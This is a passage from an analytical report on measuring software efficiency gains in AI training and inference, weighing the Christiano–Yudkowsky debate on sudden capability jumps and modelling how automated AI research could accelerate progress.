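A better approach is to estimate the backlog separately. A forecaster can list published ideas that no working program uses, look for experiments that show how much they would help, and treat the result as a one-time gain that a small team could achieve quickly. The law then applies only to progress from new ideas. For integer programming in 1997, this list would have been easy to start because researchers had already demonstrated cutting planes on two commercial programs. But experts can overlook published ideas, as the company behind Zcash did when it expected no major optimizations.

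## Apply the measures to AI training and inference

AI developers use computation to train a model, which means adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well, and then to run it, which is called inference. Training efficiency is how little computation it takes to train a model to a fixed level of performance, and inference efficiency is how little it takes to get a result of fixed quality from the trained model. Researchers usually count this computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications.

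A developer can often reduce the computation needed for training by using more in inference, or the reverse. A small model trained for much longer than usual can match the quality of a larger one and take less computation to run. Tadepalli cites an estimate that using 10 to 100 times as much computation in training cuts inference computation by a factor of about ten. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, make the opposite trade. They perform as well as ordinary models trained with about ten times as much computation, but they use much more computation for each answer.

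As with solvers, both measures need a fixed target, because otherwise a larger budget would look like better software. Language models have no equivalent of a proven optimum, so researchers must choose a target. They often use the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word or piece of a word. At a loss of 3.28, the model gives the correct next word or piece a typical probability of about 4 percent. The alternative is a score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. Benchmark scores are closer to what users care about, but developers can train for a benchmark, and most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two.

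### When AI became urgent

AI training could reasonably be said to have become economically urgent at several points, including 2012 and 2020. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network, won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and researchers moved into the field. Spending was still small. Even in 2019, the computation for OpenAI's language model GPT-2 cost only about $43,000. In 2020 OpenAI researchers showed that a language model's loss falls predictably with more computation. That gave companies a reason to spend more, and OpenAI's GPT-3, released the same year, took more than a hundred times as much computation as GPT-2.

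The largest rise in spending followed the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. OpenAI's staff has since grown about 2.3-fold a year, according to figures that Tadepalli collects. Anthropic spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) noted that developers had announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centers by February 2026.

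Late 2022 is the best date for the surge of money into AI, but serious research was already a decade old by then. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grow by only about 23 percent a year, so the leading companies have probably hired many people who already worked on AI.

### The early estimates

In an influential early estimate published in 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that the computation needed to match AlexNet's accuracy had fallen 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. Training efficiency had therefore doubled about every 15 months.

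Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI made the standard estimate of software efficiency gains in language models in 2024. They fitted a statistical model to data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The total gain was about 22,000-fold.

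This estimate assumes that all developers have equally good software at any given time. But the developers with the largest computing budgets may also have the best software, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better software from the effect of more computing. The economist Parker Whitfill argues that correcting for this could reduce the estimated progress by about a factor of ten.

### Most of the gain depends on scale

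A total of 22,000 doesn't show which improvements mattered. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out by experiment. They took a small modern language model, replaced its components with older versions, and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same loss. The components included:

- the activation function, a simple nonlinear step inside the network
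- the method of encoding word order
- normalization, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a stable range
- the optimizer, which decides how to adjust the model after each batch of text
- the schedule for making those adjustments smaller over time

Most of these changes saved less than a factor of two, and the schedule made almost no difference.

The team also compared the modern model, a Transformer, with the LSTM, the leading design before 2017. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time, while a Transformer can relate all the words in a passage to each other at once. At small scale, all the tested changes together, including the switch to the Transformer, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying their separate effects gives 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap, as they do in optimization solvers. Published estimates for better training data, better ways of splitting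 up text, and networks that use only some of their parts for each word raise the total to about 76. The 2024 estimate is still 290 times larger.

Most of this gap closes when the models get larger. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes. To reach a fairly poor level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer. To reach a better level, it needed 29 times as much, and at 2017 computing budgets it would have needed about 77 times as much.

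The gap widens because the Transformer gets more benefit from extra computation. Suppose the loss, minus the part that no model can remove, falls in proportion to C^(−a) for an LSTM trained with computation C, and to C^(−b) for a Transformer, where b is larger than a. A Transformer can then match the LSTM with an amount of computation proportional to C^(a/b), so the saving grows as

C^(1 − a/b).

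If a were two-thirds of b, the saving would grow as the cube root of C, so a thousand times more computation would make the saving ten times larger, even with no new ideas.

The other scale-dependent gain came from correcting a mistake in how developers divided computation between a larger model and more training text. The rule that OpenAI researchers published in 2020 favored larger models too strongly. In 2022 DeepMind researchers showed, with a model called Chinchilla, that model size and training text should grow at the same rate. The mistake had wasted little computation in the small models used to derive the old rule, but it wasted much more as models grew.

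The table shows the reconstructed gain from 2012 to 2023 at a 2023 budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

| Change | Gain | Share of the doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Correcting the balance of model size and text | 3.7× | 16% |
| Everything else in the reconstruction | 2.6× | 12% |
| **Total** | **about 3,360×** | |

The exact total is uncertain. An earlier version of the paper put it at 6,930, the figure that Tadepalli uses. The LSTM experiments used less than 10^17 FLOP, as Epoch AI points out, so the result for 2023 is an extrapolation over five orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent years learning to train large Transformers, while hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs, so better tuning might narrow the gap. However, the two scale-dependent changes still account for most of the reconstructed progress when the difference between the exponents is 25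 percent larger or smaller.

### Slack that appears as budgets grow

These results show that algorithmic slack in AI depends on the computing budget. The reconstruction gives a 3,360-fold gain at the budgets of 2023, but only about 20-fold at 10^16 FLOP. Notable models' computing budgets have grown about 4.1-fold a year, which implies a typical budget of around 2 × 10^15 FLOP in 2012. A developer who had known all the tested improvements in 2012 would therefore have needed perhaps 8 to 20 times less computation, before counting any gain from better data. Most of the 3,360-fold gain was not available on the hardware of the time, much as Stockfish's neural network would have been of little use on a 1994 computer. It became available as companies bought more computation.

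The measured rate of progress also depends on which old design we use for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a developer who trains the same kind of modern Transformer every year with a growing budget. Its efficiency appears to rise by 63 percent a year when compared with an LSTM, but it remains twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer throughout, so that comparison shows no progress. A fast historical rate therefore does not guarantee that researchers are still finding useful ideas.

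Ideas whose savings grow with scale are also easy to overlook. An idea that saves 20 percent in a small experiment might save a factor of ten in a large model, but nobody finds out until someone pays to test it at that scale. AI may therefore have a theoretical backlog that forecasters can't identify from papers and small-scale tests alone.

### An independent estimate from benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated training efficiency without any LSTM experiments. They first dealt with the short life of benchmarks by putting many of them on one scale. If two models have taken different tests but share one test with a third model, the shared results make all three comparable. The method assumes that

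score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent, so a model scores 50 percent when its capability equals the difficulty. The team fitted this formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

To separate the effects of software and computation, the team looked at three generations of Meta's Llama models. Models within a generation share software and data but differ in training computation. On average, doubling the computation added about 0.12 units of capability. But the leading models gained about 0.3 units a year more than their extra computation could explain. That is equivalent to about 2.5 doublings of computation a year, so training efficiency rose roughly sixfold annually.

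The three Llama generations give central estimates of 4-, 5- and 20-fold a year, with a full range from no gain to 50-fold. The method also assumes that an improvement gives the same proportional saving at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues' experiments contradict. The method therefore supports the conclusion that progress is fast, but can't show how much of that progress depends on larger budgets.

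### Why the recent estimates disagree

Other recent estimates vary even more. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed that efficiency was growing about fourfold a year, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that it grew by a factor of 16 to 60 a year from 2023 to 2025. In February 2026 Epoch AI published a best guess of a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50.

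Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. The MIRI estimate uses only models that reached some level of capability with less computation than any earlier model. It therefore measures how quickly a developer can catch up with an existing capability, which is easier than reaching it first. A latecomer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the original model's performance with 3 percent of the training computation. That 3 percent excludes the computation used to train the original, which makes software progress look faster than it was. Distillation is probably not the whole explanation, since some studies that try to exclude distilled models also find very fast progress.

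Short time spans exaggerate the rates further. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training computation. If that rate held for a year, efficiency would improve by a factor of 5^12, or over 200 million.

The estimates also differ in how they treat data. The 2024 estimate and Gundlach and colleagues' experiments mostly concern the design and training of the network, while benchmark scores also reflect better training text and training on particular kinds of task. Epoch AI notes that a tenfold annual gain would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times as efficient as GPT-2, released almost six years earlier, though the two networks are not very different. Better data probably explains much of the difference in efficiency. It would also fit with models improving during 2025 without much growth in training computation, which scale-dependent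 gains can't easily explain.

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much computation to train as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad test of knowledge, which suggests a more moderate efficiency gain of two to five times a year. That range seems safest for planning, with higher rates for companies copying a capability someone else has already achieved.

### Estimating inference efficiency from prices

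Companies rarely publish how much computation an answer takes, so researchers estimate inference efficiency from prices. They track the lowest price of any model that reaches a fixed score over time. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the most useful for this because competition between the companies that host them keeps prices close to costs.

Tadepalli estimates that the computation needed for a fixed score on GPQA Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, fell by a factor of 3.2 a year between April 2024 and November 2025 (90 percent interval 1.5 to 6.8). This excludes hardware improvement of about 1.3-fold a year. The 3.2 figure is close to the 2024 estimate for training.

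Raw prices have fallen much faster, by factors of 9 to 900 a year depending on the benchmark and the score. This fall also reflects hardware, profit margins and the extra training that makes small models better, so it greatly overstates the gain in software efficiency. A customer can still reasonably use raw prices to plan a budget.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

Public speed contests most closely resemble the solver tests because the hardware and the target stay fixed. In the NanoGPT speedrun, contestants train a language model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100 graphics processors. The training data is fixed too, and every record comes with its code.

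The table combines times from *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, Wang (2026), and METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems.

| Date | Record | Doubling time since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 min | |
| January 2025 | about 3 min | 2 months |
| July 2025 | about 3 min | Almost no progress |
| About October 2025 | 2 min 20 s | 8 months |
| March 2026 | 1 min 26 s | 7 months |
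| June 2026 | 1 min 17 s | 20 months |

The time fell 15-fold in the first eight months and then hardly changed for half a year. From January 2025 to June 2026, speed doubled only about every 14 months.

METR classified all 77 records up to March 2026 by the origin of their main idea. Ideas that contestants took directly from a paper or software library made training 6.7 times faster. Ideas they adapted from elsewhere contributed a factor of 3.0, and ideas they invented a factor of 1.6. Only one of the first 20 records used a new idea, an optimizer called Muon that developers of much larger models later adopted. A third of the later records used new ideas. The contestants thus cleared a theoretical backlog first, as the developers of CPLEX did in 1998, and then had to do their own research.

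The right doubling time depends on which start date we use. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), a post by one of Gundlach's team, treats the roughly 30-fold gain as the field's progress since the original GPT-2 in 2019, which comes to about 1.6-fold a year. METR measures almost the same gain over the 22 months of the contest. Both choices are reasonable, because the field took seven years to produce the ideas and code that a few dozen contestants combined in less than two.

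Later gains have required a lot of testing. A separate track of the contest measures training steps instead of time, and contestants may change only the optimizer and a few related settings. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), AI agents used about 10,000 training runs to reduce the number of steps from 2,990 to 2,930, or 2 percent. By August the human record was 2,600. Prime Intellect then tested newer agents without internet access, and none found a fundamentally new method.

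Some of the gains might not carry over to large models. The post finds similar savings in a version of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters, about twelve times as many as the contest model, but even that version is tiny by current standards. Unlike the Transformer, none of the contest's improvements clearly becomes more valuable as models grow.

In another contest, run by the nanochat project, the target is the largest GPT-2's benchmark score instead of a loss. Willison (2026) quotes the project's founder, Andrej Karpathy, as saying that the cost of matching GPT-2 fell from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 in January 2026. Cheaper computation accounts for a factor of about 11 in this roughly 600-fold drop. The remaining factor of 55 implies that software efficiency doubled every 14 or 15 months.

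Whitfill's estimate for GPT-2 is much higher, a 707-fold speed-up in training time on fixed hardware. It includes gains from less precise numbers and better use of the processor's memory, which speed up training without reducing the number of operations. When they count only operations, Whitfill and Gundlach both find a gain of about 1.6- to 1.7-fold a year.

### AI compared with the solvers

The table converts the main estimates into doubling times.

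| Measure | Gain per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Matching AlexNet, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | 15 months |
| Language models, 2024 estimate | 2.7× | 8 months |
| Gundlach and colleagues, growing budgets | 2.1× | 11 months |
| GPT-2-sized models, operations only | 1.6–1.7× | 16–18 months |
| Ho and colleagues, benchmarks | 6× (1–50×) | 5 months |
| MIRI, catching up | 16–60× | 2–3 months |
| Inference, from prices | 3.2× | 7 months |

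For small models of fixed size, AI software has improved about as fast as the better-known solvers did when they were improving quickly. Linear programming software doubled in efficiency about every 17 months between 1988 and 2004, and Stockfish every 19 months between 2013 and 2021. AI looks clearly faster only at the growing budgets of the leading developers, or when measured by benchmark scores. AI had far more researchers than either field, so its similar speed at small scale doesn't suggest unusually high returns to research.

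### Did progress quicken after 2022?

The 2024 estimate of about threefold a year covers 2012 to 2023, while most of the higher figures cover the years since. The difference can't show that the surge of money sped up progress severalfold, because the later studies use different methods and count more kinds of improvement.

A better test applies one method to the whole period. Ho and colleagues looked for a change in the trend of the leading models' capability and found one in April 2024, about a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. Capability rose by 0.35 units a year before that date and by 0.69 after it, almost twice as fast. The evidence is suggestive at best, because when they ran the same test on simulated data with a steady trend, they found an acceleration 38 percent of the time.

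METR's measurements of the length of software tasks that AI models can complete show a similar trend. That length doubled every 196 days over the whole period from 2019 to 2025, but every 131 days from 2023 on.

Capability can rise because of larger budgets as well as better software, and the reasoning models that appeared in late 2024 use more computation per answer. A twofold acceleration in capability therefore doesn't establish a twofold acceleration in software efficiency. Even if software efficiency did accelerate twofold, that would be modest compared with the increase in effort. At a growth rate of 2.3-fold a year, OpenAI's staff would have roughly tripled between ChatGPT's release and April 2024.

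Better data on training computation would help most. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that outside estimates for models released since 2024 are uncertain and asks AI companies to publish the actual figures. With those figures, researchers could use the same method to measure software efficiency before and after the surge.

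## Judge whether unused efficiency could produce a sudden jump

If AI developers found a large amount of algorithmic slack and used it up within months, AI systems might become much more capable with little warning. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, thinks this is fairly unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the 2000s, thinks it could easily happen.

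### The argument for smooth progress

Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues that a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI is easier to build than the real thing, so somebody will build it first. That version would already transform the economy, and the next would be only somewhat better. When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the essay online in September 2021, Christiano explained why he did not expect much unused slack. His reasoning has three premises:

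1. A valuable problem attracts money and researchers.
2. The researchers use up easy improvements about as fast as these become available.
3. AI will have enormous funding well before it is powerful enough to transform the world.

If all three are true, no project can get far ahead by finding easy gains everyone else missed. Christiano accepts that one fix can take an individual project from useless to working, but he thinks the leading projects have already "picked the low hanging fruit".

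Smooth progress could still be very fast. Christiano predicts that world output will double within four years before it first doubles within one, whereas a doubling now takes about 25 years. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* notes that continuous progress can be dangerous. Christiano also gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

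### The premises against the record

Money attracted effort quickly in the DNA, Zcash and Ethereum cases. But oil companies paid for research on linear programming throughout the 1970s while the basic methods hardly changed. So the first premise is only sometimes true.

Integer programming is the hardest case to reconcile with the second premise. It had paying customers and competing vendors, yet a backlog of cutting-plane techniques remained unimplemented until CPLEX 6.5 in 1998. In 1997, CPLEX still lacked easy improvements that would make it ten times faster.

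Christiano could reply that very few people worked on these programs, while AI has far more researchers reading the same papers. The jump was also smaller than it sounds, because other improvements were arriving quickly. At the average pace of the other CPLEX releases between 1991 and 2007, a tenfold gain would have taken four to five years. (At the slower pace that direct comparisons show for 2002 to 2012, it would have taken 15.)

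The third premise was still a forecast in 2021, when Christiano put spending on AI research at roughly $10 billion a year. It has largely come true with the surge of spending since ChatGPT. But the speed of the increase also matters. Christiano said his view would move toward Yudkowsky's if the world had spent $100 billion on research in all of history and then spent $1 trillion in a single year. Anthropic's spending on computing has grown more slowly than that, at a little over fourfold a year since 2023, but this still leaves little time to use up easy gains at each new scale.

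Scale also weakens the conclusion. Some unused efficiency in AI appears only as computing budgets grow, so researchers could not have exploited it earlier, however many were looking for it.

### The argument for a jump

Yudkowsky's main objection is that heavy spending on a field doesn't mean heavy spending on the method that turns out to work. People were spending a lot on transport when the Wright brothers built their aircraft, and on weapons when physicists built the first nuclear reactor, but very little of that money went to either project. Companies were investing billions in better software when DeepMind built AlphaGo, its program for the board game Go, but no other team of about 15 people with comparable hardware was trying to build a similar system.

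Christiano is right only if nobody can spend $1 billion on the crucial method before someone else has spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky sees no reason to assume this. Innovators often succeed because they know something that others could have found out but haven't.

Benchmarks might not reveal such a method in time. Yudkowsky suggests that it could at first bring no big improvement on the usual tasks but improve much faster with scale on tasks that few people measure. Once a small version worked, its developers could make it 100 times larger by using 100 times as many processors, which might take very little time if the processors were already in data centers. AI Impacts describes the opposite case, in which the software arrives while suitable hardware is still expensive, so the first powerful AI systems remain rare.

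Yudkowsky's favorite precedent is human evolution. Chimpanzees and humans have similar brains, but only humans build nuclear reactors and spacecraft. A fairly small change in design evidently produced a huge range of new abilities. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so it could easily miss a simple change that would have helped, whereas AI companies look for such changes all the time. Yudkowsky answers that the example still proves that such changes exist, and that developers could come across one suddenly.

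Christiano also argues that inventions usually start out too weak to matter and attract competitors as they improve. The Wright brothers' aircraft had to get much better before it was important. Nuclear weapons are the best counterexample, but the Manhattan Project took years and cost tens of billions of dollars, and the United States accounted for about 35 percent of the world's munitions spending.

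This reply is weaker for software than for aircraft. An aircraft maker has to build factories before a better design has much effect, but an AI developer can run a better program on the chips it already has. Competitors have chips too, so its lead might be short, but the whole field would still have improved suddenly.

The Transformer is a useful test of whether efficiency can jump suddenly. Yudkowsky asked whether it made graphs of AI performance jump, and Christiano thought it made little difference compared with the steady growth of models. Gundlach and colleagues later estimated that it reduced the computation needed 77-fold at 2017 computing budgets, which equals four to six years of progress if efficiency doubles every 8 to 11 months. The actual jump in 2017 was smaller because the first Transformers lacked many later refinements.

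### Jumps in the history of technology

AI Impacts searched 38 technological trends for jumps and measured each jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that ten events produced jumps of more than 100 years, clearly outside any plausible extension of the trend. Another five produced clear jumps of 10 to 100 years. In 48 further cases, the earlier trend was too noisy or too short to be sure of a jump.

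AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* counts a jump equal to at least ten years of progress at the previous rate in 20 of the 38 trends. The clear jumps of over a hundred years account for about 14 percent of the progress in an average trend. These numbers overstate how common jumps are, because AI Impacts chose many of the trends after someone suggested they might contain one.

Several of the jumps occurred when a technology passed a threshold. Ships held the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until 1919, when an aircraft made the trip about four times as fast. Aircraft had been getting faster for years, but none could fly far enough. If the Wright brothers' first aircraft could have flown that far in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships.

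Others came from new physics. Over about a thousand years, the best explosives had improved from roughly half as powerful as TNT by weight to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT by weight. Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, fit Yudkowsky's argument especially well, because an accepted theoretical limit had led physicists to underestimate how much improvement was possible. Physicists understood the leading theory to rule out superconductivity above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found an unexpected type of material that superconducted at about that temperature, and a year later a related material did so above 90 kelvin.

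The Paris Gun, which Germany used in the First World War, fired shells 25 miles high, when the previous record was about one mile. Weak demand probably explains this jump. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been possible for some time but not worth building, since it was inaccurate and carried a small payload.

Trends in product features, such as ship size, averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for other trends. This fits Christiano's view that jumps happen where people have made little effort. But Grace leaves open whether jumps become rarer when more effort goes directly into improving a measure. The two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and image recognition, had no jump equal to ten or more years of progress.

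That is not very reassuring in a field that moves as fast as AI. If training efficiency doubles every 8.4 months, ten years of progress is about a 20,000-fold gain. A sudden tenfold gain would surprise the industry, but AI Impacts would not classify it as a substantial jump because it would be only 2.3 years ahead of the trend.

### AlphaGo

According to *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, the study also leaves out Go, even though AI Impacts once listed hardware-adjusted progress in Go as a particularly important case to check. Go was a small field that suddenly received large resources when DeepMind assigned a whole team to it.

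In a follow-up discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, Christiano estimated how far DeepMind had moved ahead of the trend in computer Go. Go players measure differences in strength in stones, the extra pieces a weaker player gets at the start. Programs had improved by about one stone a year since 1980. The first published version of AlphaGo was four or five stones stronger than the best programs of four years earlier, so it was roughly on trend.

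DeepMind then kept improving it. By the company's own ratings, its strongest version in 2017 was about 3,200 Elo points above the best program of 2012. At the earlier pace of about 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years instead of five, which put DeepMind 11 years ahead. Christiano attributed at least two of those years to more hardware during play, and noted that games between versions of the same program exaggerate differences in strength. He first estimated the lead at five or six years, but eventually settled on about ten.

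Yudkowsky was skeptical of measuring progress in stones and of the ratings for the 2012 programs. The old trend also may not have continued. Go programs of the time chose moves by simulating many possible games, and Gwern, a commenter quoted by Astral Codex Ten, says that progress with this method had stalled. Without neural networks, such programs still could not approach human champions in 2021. If the old trend was about to flatten, DeepMind was more than ten years ahead of where Go programs would otherwise have been.

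Some of that lead came from spending on computation rather than from software efficiency. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* finds that the computation used in the largest AI training runs grew 300,000-fold between those two systems, mainly because researchers used more chips and were willing to pay for them. Christiano's deduction for hardware covers only the chips the program used during play, not those used to train it. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) notes that AlphaGo's rating rose only about linearly as its hardware grew exponentially, so hardware alone would have been an expensive way to gain 3,200 points. New methods also mattered, but these figures aren't enough to separate their effect from that of the spending.

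AlphaGo is good evidence that progress on a neglected problem can jump ahead by about ten years when a rich company takes it up. It is weaker evidence about language models, because they already receive the largest budgets in AI. A closer parallel to AlphaGo would be a neglected method that suddenly received a language model's budget.

### From efficiency to capability

Developers can turn an efficiency gain into a capability gain by using the saved computation for a larger model or a longer search. The size of the capability gain depends on how performance grows with computation.

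Suppose a new method gets the same result with a tenth of the computation. If a chess engine used the saved computation to search longer, it would gain 143 × ln 10, or about 329 Elo points, according to the conversion formula for Stockfish. The new version would score about 87 percent against the old one. The gain would be smaller in long games.

For language models, each doubling of training computation adds 0.12 units on Ho and colleagues' capability scale. A tenfold efficiency gain is equivalent to 3.3 doublings, or about 0.4 units. The leading models have gained about 0.69 units a year since April 2024, so a tenfold efficiency gain overnight would equal about seven months of progress at that rate.

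Seven months of progress can look small or huge, depending on the test. The table uses Ho and colleagues' formula to show how much a gain of 0.4 units would raise scores on three invented tests. A higher α means scores rise more steeply with capability.

| Test | Difficulty above the old model's capability | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual (α = 2) | 0.2 units | 40% | 60% |
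| Steep (α = 15) | 0.2 units | 5% | 95% |
| Steep (α = 15) | 1 unit | about 0% | about 0% |

The efficiency gain is the same on all three tests, but on the second it takes the model from nearly useless to nearly perfect, while on the third nobody would notice any change.

Gwern makes a similar point about GPT-3. The model's ability to predict text improved smoothly on that of earlier models, but nobody could have used that measure to tell which tasks it would suddenly be able to do. Yudkowsky concludes that smooth graphs don't help much in predicting when AI will gain the abilities that matter most. Christiano replies that he expects practical measures, such as revenue and the number of jobs AI does, to grow smoothly too.

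Christiano's reply is convincing for broad measures such as revenue. Revenue comes from many tasks, and AI will become good enough at them at different times, so the total can rise smoothly even if each task has a sharp threshold. The reply is less convincing for a single dangerous ability, such as designing a new weapon, because that ability could change suddenly even while revenue grows smoothly.

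If the gain applies to inference, developers could also run ten times as many copies of the same model. Each copy would be no more capable, but together they could do ten times as much work, including AI research.

### Signs of an overhang

Working demonstrations that no major product uses are probably the clearest advance sign of a sudden jump. Two such demonstrations of cutting planes existed more than ten years before CPLEX 6.5. In AI, unused methods are hard for outsiders to identify because companies keep many details of their models secret, so a method that seems unused may already be in every leading model.

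A method's savings may also grow with scale, which researchers can check by training models with the old and new methods at several computing budgets. If the new method saves a factor of 1.2 in a small experiment and 2.4 with a hundred times as much computation, the same pattern would give 4.8 after another hundredfold increase and 9.6 after one more. Such extrapolations can fail, so a single test at a much larger scale would be more informative than many additional small ones.

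Another warning sign is a rival approach that is still behind but improving faster. Grace points out that forecasters could have predicted the 1957 jump in the speed of intercontinental weapons, because rockets were improving faster than aircraft and would be far ahead by the time they could cross an ocean. Similarly, shogi programmers were already using an efficient neural network two years before the chess program Stockfish adopted it. A forecaster who followed only Stockfish, the leading chess program, would have missed it.

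Large performance differences between programs that do the same job also suggest unused efficiency, as they did for linear programming solvers in 1986. Where no such comparison exists, a contest like the one for Zcash can provide one cheaply.

A first jump may be a sign that more are coming. In 15 of AI Impacts' 38 trends, the rate of progress changed sharply at least once, and in 14 of those a change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. With the superconductors, for example, the first new material was barely above the old trend, and the big jump came a year later.

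Experts' confidence that little room for improvement remains is weak evidence against an overhang. Specialists were wrong about linear programming in the 1980s, superconductors before 1986 and Zcash's puzzle in 2016. Finding none of the other signs is somewhat better evidence, but it can't rule out a method that one company is keeping secret or that nobody has thought of yet.

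## Judge what a surge of automated research would do

Software efficiency could also rise very quickly without a large discovery if AI systems took over the research. The individual improvements could be ordinary, but a far larger workforce would be looking for them.

Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one leading AI company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. Such companies now employ thousands. The research group Forethought assumes a smaller, 900-fold increase in research labor, in which 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast replace each human researcher.

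The solver record contains nothing close to a 900-fold surge in research effort. Completed tests of Stockfish grew about tenfold in eleven years. If the law fitted to Stockfish held for a sudden 900-fold surge, progress would at first be 14 times as fast. Efficiency would rise about 270-fold in three and a half years, by which time the pace would have fallen back to its old level. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the data. It is also generous, because effort on Stockfish is measured by the number of tests, so a 900-fold surge includes 900 times as much computation for testing. Adding AI researchers would not supply that computation.

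### When software supplies the researchers

The surge might also keep growing. If a company's chips can run 100,000 AI researchers and somebody doubles the efficiency of inference, the same chips can run 200,000. Research effort I then grows in proportion to efficiency A, so we can replace I with A in the law that relates effort to progress:

(dA/dt)/A = θ A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up as A rises if r, which is λ/β, is above 1, and slows down if r is below 1. At r = 1, each doubling of efficiency adds just enough researchers to produce the next doubling in the same time. Above 1, the doublings keep getting faster without more chips or human staff, which Forethought calls a software intelligence explosion.

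The table shows an invented case in which the first doubling takes one month and λ has Stockfish's value of 0.392.

| r | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten (a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 11.5 months | 45 months |
| 0.82 (Stockfish) | 1.7 months | 13 months |
| 1.0 | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 0.4 months | 7 months |
| 3.5 | 0.2 months | 5 months |

Whether r is above 1 matters greatly in the long run, because above 1 the equation gives infinite efficiency within a finite time, though real software would reach its limits first. But the first thousandfold gain takes only about twice as long at an r of 0.82 as at 1.5. For a forecast of the first year or two, the initial pace can matter more than whether r is slightly above or below 1. A higher λ would make the rows differ more.

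### How fast and how far

In a March 2025 Forethought report, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson compare growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of researchers and argue that r is probably above 1. For language models, they settle on an efficiency doubling time of about six months, halfway between estimates of eight months for training and about four months based on the price of running models. Tadepalli lists their range for r as 1 to 4.

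Eth and Davidson use the simple division that gives 2.4 for Stockfish instead of the fitted 0.82, so they may overstate r. But their method also leaves out gains that are hard to express as saved computation, such as the changes that turned GPT-3.5 into ChatGPT. They think new abilities of this kind may have contributed more than efficiency did.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) simulates what would happen after full automation if computing power stayed constant. The initial speed-up rests largely on guesses by five AI researchers about how much a workforce 900 times larger would accelerate AI progress. Their answers ranged from 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. Forethought assumes that software accounts for half of AI progress, so it converts that mean into a tenfold speed-up of software. After considering other methods, it uses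 a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8.

Forethought adjusts the historical estimates of r to allow for limited computation and for AI researchers becoming smarter. This gives a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.

The simulation also requires an estimate of how much more efficient the algorithms could become. Forethought supposes that the first fully automated researchers take 10^28 FLOP to train, and estimates that training could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning. Better data and learning algorithms might then add another 2 to 12 orders of magnitude, for a total of 6 to 16. Forethought says this involves a fair amount of guesswork. Experts on linear programming failed to foresee an improvement of a few thousand times, so a range of ten orders of magnitude is probably not too wide.

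With these inputs, Forethought estimates about a 60 percent chance that software alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would produce more than ten.

Much of this forecast depends on the initial speed-up. Even if the speed-up stayed constant at eightfold, one year would bring eight years of software progress. Forethought counts that as four years of overall AI progress, which is already more than three.

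With values from the middle of Forethought's ranges, the acceleration would also be brief. The simulation lowers r by the same amount with each doubling, until r reaches zero at the limit of what software can do. If r starts at 1.2 and the limit is ten orders of magnitude away, r falls below 1 after about five and a half doublings, a 45-fold gain. Progress would then be slowing down, though it would still be much faster than today.

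### Experiments need computation

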